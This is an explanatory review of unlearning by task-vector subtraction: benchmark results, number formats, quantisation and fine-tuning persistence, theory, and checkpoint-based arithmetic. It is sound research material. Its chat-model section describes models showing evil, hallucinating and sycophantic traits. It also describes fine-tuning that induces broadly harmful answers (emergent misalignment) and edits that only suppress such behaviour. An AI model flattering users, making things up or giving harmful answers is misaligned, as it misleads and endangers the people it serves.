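# Unlearning by task-vector subtraction and its robustness to fine-tuning and changes of numerical precision

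## Task vectors, unlearning and number formats

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove something it learned, such as an unwanted behavior, a skill or the contents of certain documents, without training a new model from scratch. One way to attempt this that takes little computation is to add to or subtract from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) tried this on GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained the model further on toxic internet comments, then subtracted its weights before this training from its weights after. The differences, one for each weight, form a task vector, written τ. Adding τ to the original weights gives the toxic model. Subtracting it from them reduced the share of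 toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The edited weights are θ − λτ, where θ stands for the original weights and λ, the scale, sets how much of τ to subtract.

Those percentages describe the model right after the edit. They don't measure whether the toxicity stays away after someone trains the model further, for example on customer-service chats, or rounds its weights so that it fits on a laptop. Most researchers who have tested this kind of persistence worked on models unlearned by further training against the unwanted material, so their results apply to subtraction only by inference.

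### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, narrower dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so τ has as many entries as the model has weights. To save computing resources, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), one of the two starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins, and both have rank 32, meaning their thin side is 32 numbers wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that leaves about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. The developer can afterwards merge the adapter by adding the product to the frozen weights and saving the result as an ordinary model. The product is then the task vector for that matrix, apart from any rounding on saving.

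*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) also uses the term "task vector", but for a quantity found in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). The term is not used in that sense here.

### Behaviours, skills and data

The toxicity edit targets a behaviour, but Ilharco and colleagues also subtracted vectors for skills, such as recognising traffic signs or reading text in pictures. Other unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data, for instance one person's records or the text of a novel, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from this work. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed. The retain set is the data, or more loosely the abilities, that the edit should not affect. The reference model is trained without the forget set, and unlearning has succeeded if nobody can tell the edited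 model apart from it.

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that the word "unlearning" should be kept for this third aim alone, because behaviours have no natural boundary. For example, a developer who wants a model to stop helping with bomb-making has to decide whether that covers only assembly instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) use the word more broadly in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, where they define the forget set as any outputs the developer does not want, including ones that never appeared in the training data.

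The wider usage suits task vectors, but it makes unlearning harder to verify. GPT-2's toxicity came from its original training text, and the comments used to compute τ were only similar examples. Nobody knows exactly which parts of the original text were responsible, so nobody can train a GPT-2 without them for comparison. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that requests to remove facts or abilities often face this problem, and that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed. An edit aimed at a behaviour therefore has to be judged on cruder evidence, namely how often the behaviour still appears and how well the model does at everything else.

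Skills and data can also be hard to separate. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems that its developer had no right to use. If the edited model fails on exactly those problems but still solves others of the same kind, the data may well still influence it. Whether it does depends on how good a reference model, trained without the solutions, would be at mathematics. If it would be just as good, there is nothing left to remove.

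### Suppression and removal

An unwanted output can disappear because the behaviour has been suppressed or because it has been removed. In suppression, the behaviour no longer shows, but the weights still hold most of what produces it. In removal, the weights no longer hold it, and the model would have to learn the behaviour again. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers a simple case in which a model detects which attributes are present in an input, and further training makes its output for attribute B very weak. The problem is to determine whether a small change can make the model detect B again. Amplifying the weak output is not enough, because the recovered output must correctly identify which inputs contain B.

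Retraining without the forget set does not always remove the information, however. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) covers 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that most left the supposedly lost information easy to restore. Retraining did too when it began from a pre-trained model that already had the relevant visual features. Reference models for language are usually built the same way, by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on the retain set, so a reference model that was not trained on the forget set may still contain information about its subject.

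### The gradient-based methods

Training normally lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, changing the weights to make that text less likely. The loss has no upper limit, so the weights keep moving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon starts producing gibberish.

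Their fix is negative preference optimisation (NPO). For each answer in the forget set, NPO compares the model's current probability p with its probability p₀ before unlearning, and it minimises the average of (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β). Once an answer has become very unlikely, it adds almost nothing to this average and barely changes the weights, but with β close to zero the method becomes gradient ascent again.

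Retain-set regularisation adds a second term to either method to limit damage outside the forget set. In one version, the model keeps training normally on the retain set while it unlearns the forget set. In the other, a KL-divergence penalty keeps its predictions on retain-set text close to the original model's.

Yoon and colleagues class both gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression because both change how likely the model is to produce certain text. This classification is based on what the methods optimise, so it doesn't show what remains in the weights. It also doesn't automatically apply to task-vector subtraction, which uses the edited model's outputs only to choose λ.

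### TOFU and MUSE

Much of the evidence on language models comes from two benchmarks. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. Because these authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark, so a true reference model is easy to make. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

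TOFU gives two scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so one very bad result sharply lowers the whole score. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to false answers and to a paraphrase of the true one. The score is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the reference model could come from the same distribution. A high p-value is good because it means the test found no clear difference.

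Finding no difference is weaker evidence when the forget set is small. With two authors and 40 questions, two distributions can be about 0.3 apart at their widest point (on a scale from 0 to 1) and still pass at the usual 0.05 level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the margin shrinks to about 0.1.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text. Their News corpus holds BBC articles from after August 2023, split at random into forget, retain and held-out sets. In the Books corpus the forget set is the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is fan-written wiki pages about them. MUSE has six criteria:

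- whether the model can continue a passage from the forget set word for word
- whether it can answer questions about the forget set
- whether an attacker can tell that the forget set was ever in the training data
- how well it answers questions about the retain set
- how it copes with larger forget sets
- how it copes with several requests in a row

The first two scores measure word overlap with the correct text, and lower counts as better. The target is above zero, because some of the wording and some of the answers can be guessed. On News, the model that had seen everything scored 58.4 for word-for-word continuation and 63.9 for questions about the forget set, while the reference model scored 20.8 and 33.1. Plain gradient ascent scored zero on both, but it also scored zero on the retain set, so it had stopped working as a language model.

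Lee and colleagues tested eight methods, including task-vector subtraction. They could not combine subtraction with retain-set regularisation, because building the vector involves deliberately overfitting a model to the forget set. Later comparisons have often left it out. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines the most cited benchmarks in one software package, with fine-tuning and quantisation as stress tests. Its nine unlearning methods do not include subtraction.

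### Number formats

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the weight can take only certain values, with gaps between them. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, in that some bits set the size of the number and the rest hold its significant digits, so the gaps are narrower for smaller weights. FP32, with 32 bits, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. FP16 keeps about three, but it loses accuracy on numbers below roughly 0.00006 and cannot go above 65,504. BF16 also uses 16 bits and covers the same range as FP32, but it keeps only two to three digits.

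Quantisation rounds the weights to a small set of values. In the integer formats INT8 and INT4, these values are evenly spaced within each block of weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the spacing, or step size, as Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1), where max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block and N is the number of bits. Like INT4, NF4 has 4 bits and therefore 16 values, but they are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

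The table shows the gap around a weight of 0.02. The values for the last three formats are for a block whose largest weight is 0.1.

| Format | Bits | Spacing of values | Gap near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | proportional to the weight | 0.000000002 |
| FP16 | 16 | proportional to the weight | 0.000015 |
| BF16 | 16 | proportional to the weight | 0.00012 |
| INT8 | 8 | even | 0.0008 |
| INT4 | 4 | even | 0.0125 |
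| NF4 | 4 | closer near zero | 0.0085 |

An edit of 0.0001 to this weight is tens of thousands of times the gap between adjacent representable values in FP32, a little less than one gap in BF16, and less than a hundredth of a gap in INT4.

The name of a format doesn't fully determine the rounded weights. Some newer models use NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format. In *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), five programs converted the same 8-billion-weight Llama model to NVFP4 and produced six versions, no two identical. An edit that survives one quantiser could in principle fail under another that uses the same format.

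### Who changes a released model

The most obvious reason to quantise a model is to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes in FP32, 14 in either 16-bit format and about 3.5 at 4 bits, so quantising can allow a model that would otherwise need a data-centre chip to run on an ordinary laptop. People fine-tune because a general model rarely does exactly the job they have in mind, and LoRA has reduced the computing resources needed to adapt one.

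Once a model's weights are public, its original maker cannot control whether others fine-tune or quantise it. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and noted that users increasingly publish altered models of their own. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a fivefold rise in the use of quantisation, along with a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, models derived from Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, numbered 151,448 in 2026 and were growing by about 180 to 210 a day.

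Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Of Granite's 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantised copies and 5 were fine-tunes. Two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own.

Fine-tuning and changes of numerical precision often come one after the other. To build a reasoning model, *Pramana* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on an existing model, merged them into its weights and published quantised versions for people to run at home. Its checks after merging covered the format of the answers and the quality of the reasoning. A developer in that position has no particular reason to check whether something the original developer removed has come back.

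## Building a task vector and subtracting it

The first step is to train a copy of the model to show more of the unwanted behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 to be more toxic using Civil Comments, a public collection of internet comments with toxicity scores from 0 to 1. They used only comments scoring above 0.8 and trained for five epochs, or passes through the data.

The task vector is τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, where θ_pre and θ_ft are the weights before and after fine-tuning. In the edit θ_new = θ − λτ, θ is usually θ_pre. Suppose a model has only two weights, θ_pre = (1.00, 2.00), and fine-tuning moves them to θ_ft = (1.30, 1.90). Then τ = (0.30, −0.10). With λ = 0.5, subtracting λτ = (0.15, −0.05) from θ_pre gives θ_new = (0.85, 2.05). Fine-tuning raised the first weight and lowered the second, so the edit moves the first below its original value and the second above. With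 λ = 1, the result would be (0.70, 2.10), which is as far from the original model as the fine-tuned model is, but in the opposite direction.

Neither of these edited models came from a training run. Averaging two working models gives weights that lie between them, but subtraction gives weights outside that range, so only testing can show whether the result still works. The trivial exception is when θ is the fine-tuned model itself, because subtracting all of τ then gives back the original. Real unlearning is harder because the model usually learned the unwanted material along with everything else, and nobody has a copy from just before it learned that material.

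To negate a LoRA adapter, the developer has to flip the sign of only one of its two matrices. The adapter's update is the product of the two, so flipping both signs would leave it unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe a family of methods that apply the negation inside the adapter in this way instead of to the whole model.

Subtraction works weight by weight, so both models must have the same architecture. In all their experiments, Ilharco and colleagues combined models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. Fine-tuning takes nearly all the computation, and trying another value of λ afterwards requires another round of tests but no more training.

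### Choosing λ

If λ is too small, the behaviour remains, and if λ is too large, the model gets worse at everything. The developer therefore needs held-out data for both the target behaviour, which the model should lose, and a control task, which it should still do well.

For GPT-2, Ilharco and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They chose the largest λ that kept perplexity on Wikipedia articles, their control task, within 0.5 points of the original model's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For image classifiers, they used steps of 0.05 and chose the largest λ that preserved at least 95% of the original accuracy on the control task.

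GPT-2 Large's perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, exactly the limit set by this rule. The experiment required damage to the control task to stay small, so its finding is how far the unwanted behaviour fell within that limit. The control task also can't detect damage to abilities it doesn't test.

Some later researchers don't tune λ. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes a baseline in which the developer fine-tunes on the forget set until the model overfits, then subtracts the whole vector, so λ is always 1. Subtraction could easily look worse in such a comparison than it would with a tuned λ.

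### The original experiments

The image experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by matching it to written labels. Ilharco and colleagues built a vector for each of eight tasks, including recognising car models, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They subtracted each vector from a fresh copy of CLIP. The control task was ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects. The table gives their results for ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP versions they tried, and for GPT-2 Large.

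| Model | CLIP: target accuracy (%), average of 8 tasks | CLIP: ImageNet accuracy (%) | GPT-2: toxic outputs (%) | GPT-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0 | 72.6 | 57 | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10 billion |
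| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | – | – | 1.8 | 17.2 |

The random vector was as large as the task vector in every layer but pointed in an arbitrary direction. In CLIP, both vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, but the random vector lowered target accuracy by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector. The loss in target accuracy therefore comes mostly from the direction of the edit rather than its size.

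The table's comparison isn't quite fair to gradient ascent, which performs very poorly there. It ran at full strength, while subtraction had a tuned λ. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues moved CLIP's weights only part of the way from the original to the gradient-ascent model, and this gave a better trade-off between target and control accuracy than subtraction did.

Results also varied widely around the average. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but on scenes such as churches and towers only from 68.3% to 50.8%. There are ten digits, so a model that could not tell them apart would still be right about 10% of the time. A model that scores 2.7% must still distinguish them to some extent to be wrong more often than that, which is a reason to doubt that the edit removed the skill.

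For each toxicity percentage, an automatic classifier judged 1,000 outputs that followed the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial". After subtraction, the number of toxic outputs fell from 48 to 8 for GPT-2 Large, from 43 to 18 for GPT-2 Medium, and from 37 to 25 for GPT-2 Small. The drop for GPT-2 Small could be chance, and the random vector alone gave 32. Subtraction also worked better on larger models in the image experiments. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtraction reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large too, but a lot remained.

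Ilharco and colleagues noticed that subtraction removed the most ability on tasks where fine-tuning had improved the model the most. If the model is already very good at the unwanted task, fine-tuning improves it little, and τ gives only a vague direction. They suggest this may be why subtraction was less effective at making CLIP forget celebrities' faces. This is a problem for unlearning because the abilities people most want to remove are often ones the model is already good at. Ilharco and colleagues recommend the partial gradient-ascent edit for those cases instead.

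The authors did not fine-tune or quantise a model after a subtraction in any of these tests, in the main text or the appendices. They did fine-tune some edited image classifiers, but they had built those by combining vectors to teach a new category.

### Why subtraction can be selective

A small change in the weights has a roughly proportional effect on the loss. Write L for the loss on some task and g for its gradient, the list of numbers that says how fast L rises as each weight increases. Then, approximately,

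L(θ − λτ) ≈ L(θ) − λ(g · τ) + ½λ²(τᵀHτ)

where g · τ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and H describes how the loss curves.

Fine-tuning on the target task produces a τ that lowers the loss on that task, so g · τ is negative and subtracting τ raises the loss. On an unrelated task, g · τ may be close to zero, leaving only the last term, which grows with the square of λ. Doubling λ therefore roughly doubles the intended effect but quadruples this kind of side effect, so a moderate λ can be selective when a large one isn't.

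Ilharco and colleagues found some evidence that different tasks use different directions. They measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's task vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and most pairs were close to 0. The main exceptions were among digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading numbers, and between the two satellite-image tasks.

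This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with hundreds of millions of weights, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. Selectivity depends on the angle between τ and the other task's gradient at the original weights. The other task's vector only roughly approximates that gradient, because fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradient changes along the way.

Some evidence also supports the assumption that the model behaves almost linearly near its starting weights. If it were exactly linear there, averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models would give the same outputs as running both and averaging their outputs. Ilharco and colleagues compared the accuracy of these two methods for pairs of CLIP models and found a correlation of 0.99, with averaging the outputs slightly more accurate. But this tested addition, not subtraction. *Model Merging in the Era of Large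 Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the success of task vectors to linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low along the straight line between two models. Subtraction moves the weights beyond one end of that line, so linear mode connectivity can't be the whole explanation.

### What the 2025 theorems prove

Two papers from 2025 prove parts of this account. One gives an upper bound on how much subtracting a task vector can harm other tasks, and the other gives conditions under which a model can fail one task and still perform another.

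The limit on harm comes from Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*. They make three main assumptions:

- Every task vector is short, with a squared length of at most C.
- Fine-tuning has converged, so the gradient at each fine-tuned model is zero.
- The loss on each task is smooth near that task's fine-tuned weights, with curvature of at most S.

With λ between 0 and 1, subtracting one task's vector then raises the loss on any other task by at most S × C × (3/2 + ε), where ε measures how much the vectors of different tasks overlap. Even with no overlap, the bound is still 1.5 × S × C, so keeping the vectors short matters as well as keeping their directions separate. Overfitting on the forget set tends to lengthen the vector, which weakens the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover how much the model forgets, so an edit with λ = 0 satisfies it even though the model is unchanged.

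According to *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), earlier theory treated the whole network as linear, which requires an unrealistically wide network. The paper drops that assumption, but its theory needs a very small model, a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with one layer and one attention head.

The tasks are also very simple. Each input is a sequence of tokens, and the correct label is yes if a certain pattern appears more often than its exact opposite, and no if it appears less often. The remaining tokens don't affect the label. The overlap α between two tasks measures how similar their patterns are, from −1 (opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Training starts from small random weights and uses enough neurons, large enough batches and enough steps to learn each task well.

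Li and colleagues then take a model with the vector for task 1 added and ask how much of the vector for task 2 a developer can subtract so that the model keeps task 1 and fails task 2. The answer depends on α:

- For unrelated tasks, any λ from zero upwards works, although the possible error on task 1 grows in proportion to λ.
- For opposed tasks, λ has to be above a small positive value and below a limit of the order of 1/α².
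- For aligned tasks, the theorem doesn't guarantee success for any amount of subtraction. It covers only leaving the task 2 vector out or adding a little of it, and only if the overlap is not too close to 1.

The guarantee for unrelated tasks includes λ = 0, where nothing is subtracted. The model fails task 2 at that setting because it started from random weights and received only the vector for task 1, so it never learned task 2. For unrelated tasks, the theorem shows that subtraction does limited harm, but not that it can erase a skill the model already has.

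"Failing" also has a technical meaning here, because the proof uses a loss that penalises correct answers given with too little confidence. A model can therefore count as failing the second task and still get most of that task's questions right, which seems to happen with aligned tasks.

Their experiments fit this reading. They fine-tuned an image classifier to tell odd digits from even ones, colouring the digits red or green as a clue to the answer. By changing the clue, they made pairs of tasks that were unrelated, aligned or opposed.

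| Relation between tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on the task to keep (%) | Accuracy on the task to forget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Opposed | 1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

For unrelated tasks, the model ended up guessing. For aligned tasks, the best option was to subtract nothing, which left accuracy at 90.5%. The 5% accuracy on opposed tasks, the lowest in the table, doesn't show thorough forgetting, because reversing every answer to these yes-or-no questions would give 95%.

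### When the vector carries more than the target

This overlap is hard to avoid in language models. A model fine-tuned on a novel learns the plot, but it also gets better at predicting dialogue, description and English prose in general. Both kinds of learning go into τ, so subtracting τ also removes some of the general ability.

Li and colleagues tested this with Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice* together. Then they made a task vector by fine-tuning the original Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book alone, and subtracted the vector from the model trained on all three books. They scored each model by how much of the books' wording it reproduced.

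With λ = 1, the score fell by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, 35% for the second, and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. Someone who wants all of Harry Potter removed might welcome the drop on the second book. But the drop on *Pride and Prejudice* is damage, because no reasonable request about Harry Potter would cover it.

They repeated the experiment with a LoRA vector of rank 32, training only 0.35% of the weights. The score for the first book fell by 36%, nearly as much as before, but the score for the second fell by 24% and the score for *Pride and Prejudice* by 14%. So a LoRA vector can be nearly as effective, and in this one experiment it was somewhat more selective. Their theory also predicts that a low-rank vector should be enough, at least for their small model.

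Subtracting only some entries of τ might also help. For example, *NegMerge* (2024) keeps only the entries whose sign agrees across several fine-tuned models.

### Subtraction in chat models

Most of the experiments so far used models that nobody would deploy as an assistant today. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tried ordinary task vectors on two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They built vectors for three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To test each edit, they gave the model instructions meant to bring out the trait and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100.

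The table shows the results for Llama. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. In the middle row, each trait score comes from the model with only that trait's vector subtracted.

| Vectors subtracted | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| One at a time | 8.6 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 67.0–67.6 | 75.6–76.7 |
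| All three together | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 32.9 |

Subtracting one vector at a time made the traits much weaker, even when the model was instructed to show them, and reduced its general ability only a little. Results on Qwen were similar, with the evil score, for instance, falling from 69.9 to 24.5. More tuning might have improved the edits, because Perin and colleagues picked the scale that worked best for *adding* each trait and then reversed the sign.

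Subtracting all three vectors together lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 44 points, more than halving it. Subtracting them separately had lowered it by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.4 points, about 3 in total. If the vectors had been as independent as the right angles between them suggest, and the model close to linear, the combined drop should have been far smaller. The hallucination score was also worse than after subtracting the hallucination vector alone. Liu and colleagues mention a related problem, that repeated rounds of plain subtraction can make a model unstable.

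Suppressing the three traits doesn't have to reduce performance this much. Perin and colleagues' method builds its edits from the model's activations, without fine-tuning, so the edits are not task vectors in the sense used here. With all three edits applied, Llama scored 79.2% on GSM8K, slightly above the original, and no trait scored above 2. The loss with the fine-tuned vectors therefore probably comes from their scale or from whatever they contain besides the traits.

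Results with the evil vector hint at this. Adding it to Llama lowered the GSM8K score from 77.1% to 60.0%, so the vector evidently contained something that hurt mathematical performance. In a perfectly linear model, subtracting it would have raised the score, but the score fell by about a point.

Suppressing a trait in a chat model is different from removing dangerous knowledge. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024), fine-tuning a language model on harmful material and then subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model did not remove all of the harmful knowledge.

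In their main experiments, Perin and colleagues did not fine-tune or quantise the model after the subtraction. The closest thing to a persistence test on a chat model is in Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf studied this in Qwen2.5-14B and looked for a way to remove the problem afterwards by editing the weights.

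One edit removed the part of the fine-tuning task vector that lay along directions associated with a reckless persona. That part was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not selectively reduce the misalignment. Another edit removed those directions from some of the model's weight matrices. When Nadaf then added the persona direction back to the edited model's activations at increasing strengths, the misalignment reappeared at the same strength as in the unedited model.

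This doesn't directly apply to task-vector subtraction, because Nadaf never subtracted a whole task vector, and adding a direction to the activations is not the same as fine-tuning. Nadaf also explains that the edits failed because the directions they changed hardly overlapped with the ones the fine-tuning had used to store the misalignment. A full task vector can't have this problem, because it contains every change that the fine-tuning made.

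## Choosing the checkpoint and the weights to edit

Subtraction can greatly weaken broad traits such as sycophancy, but its results on specific facts are inconsistent. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tried to make Llama 3 8B forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors. After task-vector subtraction, the model still scored 0.621 on questions about those authors, compared with 0.701 on the authors it was meant to remember. Gradient ascent lowered the score on the 20 authors to 0.028. Khan and Sohel conclude that subtraction achieved no meaningful unlearning on TOFU. Rounding the edited model to 4 bits left its score at 0.618, but this isn't evidence that unlearning survives rounding, because the model had forgotten very little beforehand.

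One of their measurements conflicts with this conclusion. A membership-inference attack is a way to guess from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. On the forget set, the attack scored 0.712 before unlearning and 0.501 after the subtraction, where 0.5 is chance. Khan and Sohel treat a score near 0.5 as a sign of successful forgetting, yet this model could still answer the questions.

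On MUSE, plain subtraction has failed in the opposite way. When Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried it on the News corpus in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, the score for questions about the forget set fell from 64.4 to 1.1, far below the reference model's 32.8, and the score for the retain set fell from 55.5 to 2.3. Asked for the half-life of a plutonium isotope, the edited model produced digits and stray words. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, got a milder result on the Books corpus. Word-for-word continuation fell from 49 to 13, near the reference model's 17, while the retain-set question score fell from 62 to 48.

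These results differ partly because each paper implements "plain subtraction" differently. Cai and colleagues computed the vector from the original model, before any training on the benchmark. Rezaei and colleagues computed it from the model being edited, as in MUSE. On News, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned at ten times the learning rate they used on TOFU and then subtracted the whole vector, whereas Rezaei and colleagues tuned the scale. Khan and Sohel report neither their scale nor how they trained the vector, but they list a running time of under a minute, compared with 8 minutes for gradient ascent. If that minute includes the fine-tuning, the vector was probably very short.

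The starting model matters because fine-tuning on a text it already knows barely changes the weights, and the changes may have little to do with the facts. The task vector is then a poorly defined direction to subtract, as with the skills CLIP already had.

### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

Rezaei and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the vector from an earlier checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Developers routinely save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a crash. The method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), works as follows:

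1. Take a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set.
2. Fine-tune it on the forget set. The change in its weights is the forget vector, τ_f.
3. If there is a retain set, fine-tune the same checkpoint on a sample of it, usually as large as the forget set. The change in weights is the retain vector, τ_r.
4. Edit the final model: θ_new = θ − λτ_f + μτ_r, where μ is a second scale.

Suppose a weight is 1.00 at the checkpoint. Later training on the forget set raises it by 0.10 and training on all other data raises it by 0.25, so it ends at 1.35. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the forget set alone gives a vector entry of about 0.10, and subtracting that from the final weight leaves 1.25, the value it would have had without the forget set. Fine-tuning the final model on the same data might move the weight by only 0.01, in either direction. A larger λ could correct for an entry that is too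 small, but not for one with the wrong sign. The example assumes that the effects of different training data add up, which is only roughly true of real models.

A developer could also go back to the checkpoint itself and use that, but the model would then lose everything it had learned since.

To test MSA on TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the edited model's answer to each question with the true answer, the reference model's answer and several false ones, and pick the one closest in meaning. Forgetting is the share of forget-set questions for which GPT-4o did not pick the true answer. Agreement is the share of those same questions for which it picked the reference model's answer. Retention is the share of retain-set questions for which it picked either the true answer or the reference model's. GPT-4o made the same choice as a human in 96% of the 200 judgments checked.

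The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 20 authors to forget. RMU is a training-based method that changes the model's internal representations of the forget set.

| Model | Forgetting | Agreement with reference | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Plain vector | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| MSA, from the chat model | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| MSA, from the base model | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
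| NPO | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Reference model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The plain vector made the model forget about as much as MSA did, but the model also lost almost half of what it should have kept. RMU did better than MSA on both forgetting and retention. Its agreement score is low because the model often refuses to answer, and Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal could reveal that someone was in the forget set. Even MSA matched the reference model on fewer than half of the questions. This is less serious than it seems, because the reference model can only guess about authors who weren't in its training data, and two models that are guessing may give different answers.

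The plain vector failed differently on OLMo 2 7B, whose developers publish its checkpoints. Its retention score was 0.82, the same as for MSA from the latest checkpoint, but its forgetting score was only 0.53, compared with 0.84 for MSA. The type of failure probably depends on the scale λ, since a badly aimed vector does little when λ is small and harms everything when λ is large.

MSA's advantage also depends on the size of the forget set. On Llama 3.2 1B with only two authors to forget, the plain vector did about as well, and results on the forget set differed by only one or two answers out of 40. With 20 authors, the plain vector's retention was 0.46 and MSA's was 0.85. TOFU's forget-quality score doesn't reflect this difference in retention, because it is calculated only on the forget set. The plain vector scored 0.86 on it and MSA scored 0.28.

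### Restoring knowledge and using older checkpoints

Another benchmark, RESTOR, tests whether unlearning can restore knowledge that bad data has displaced. Rezaei and colleagues trained models on documents containing false claims about well-known people and things, then tried to undo the damage. The model has to give the right answers again, not just become less likely to give the false ones.

Training on the false documents lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 1,051 questions from 64.8% to 44.3%. Subtracting the plain vector raised it only to 44.5%, and NPO raised it to 48.5%. MSA from the chat model recovered nearly all of the loss, reaching 64.0%.

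That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the false documents were all that the model had learned since the checkpoint. Computing the forget vector therefore largely repeated the training run that caused the damage, and subtracting it came close to simply restoring the original model. MSA from the older base model is a better test, and it still reached 59.4%.

The OLMo checkpoints make the test even harder. The table shows how MSA performed with checkpoints from different points in training. The final base model had trained on about 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) before it was trained on either benchmark.

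| Vector computed from | TOFU: forgetting | TOFU: agreement | TOFU: retention | RESTOR: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 45.7 |
| Checkpoint at 2.2 trillion | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 46.2 |
| Checkpoint at 3.7 trillion | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 47.3 |
| Checkpoint at 3.9 trillion | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 47.6 |
| Final base model | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 47.8 |
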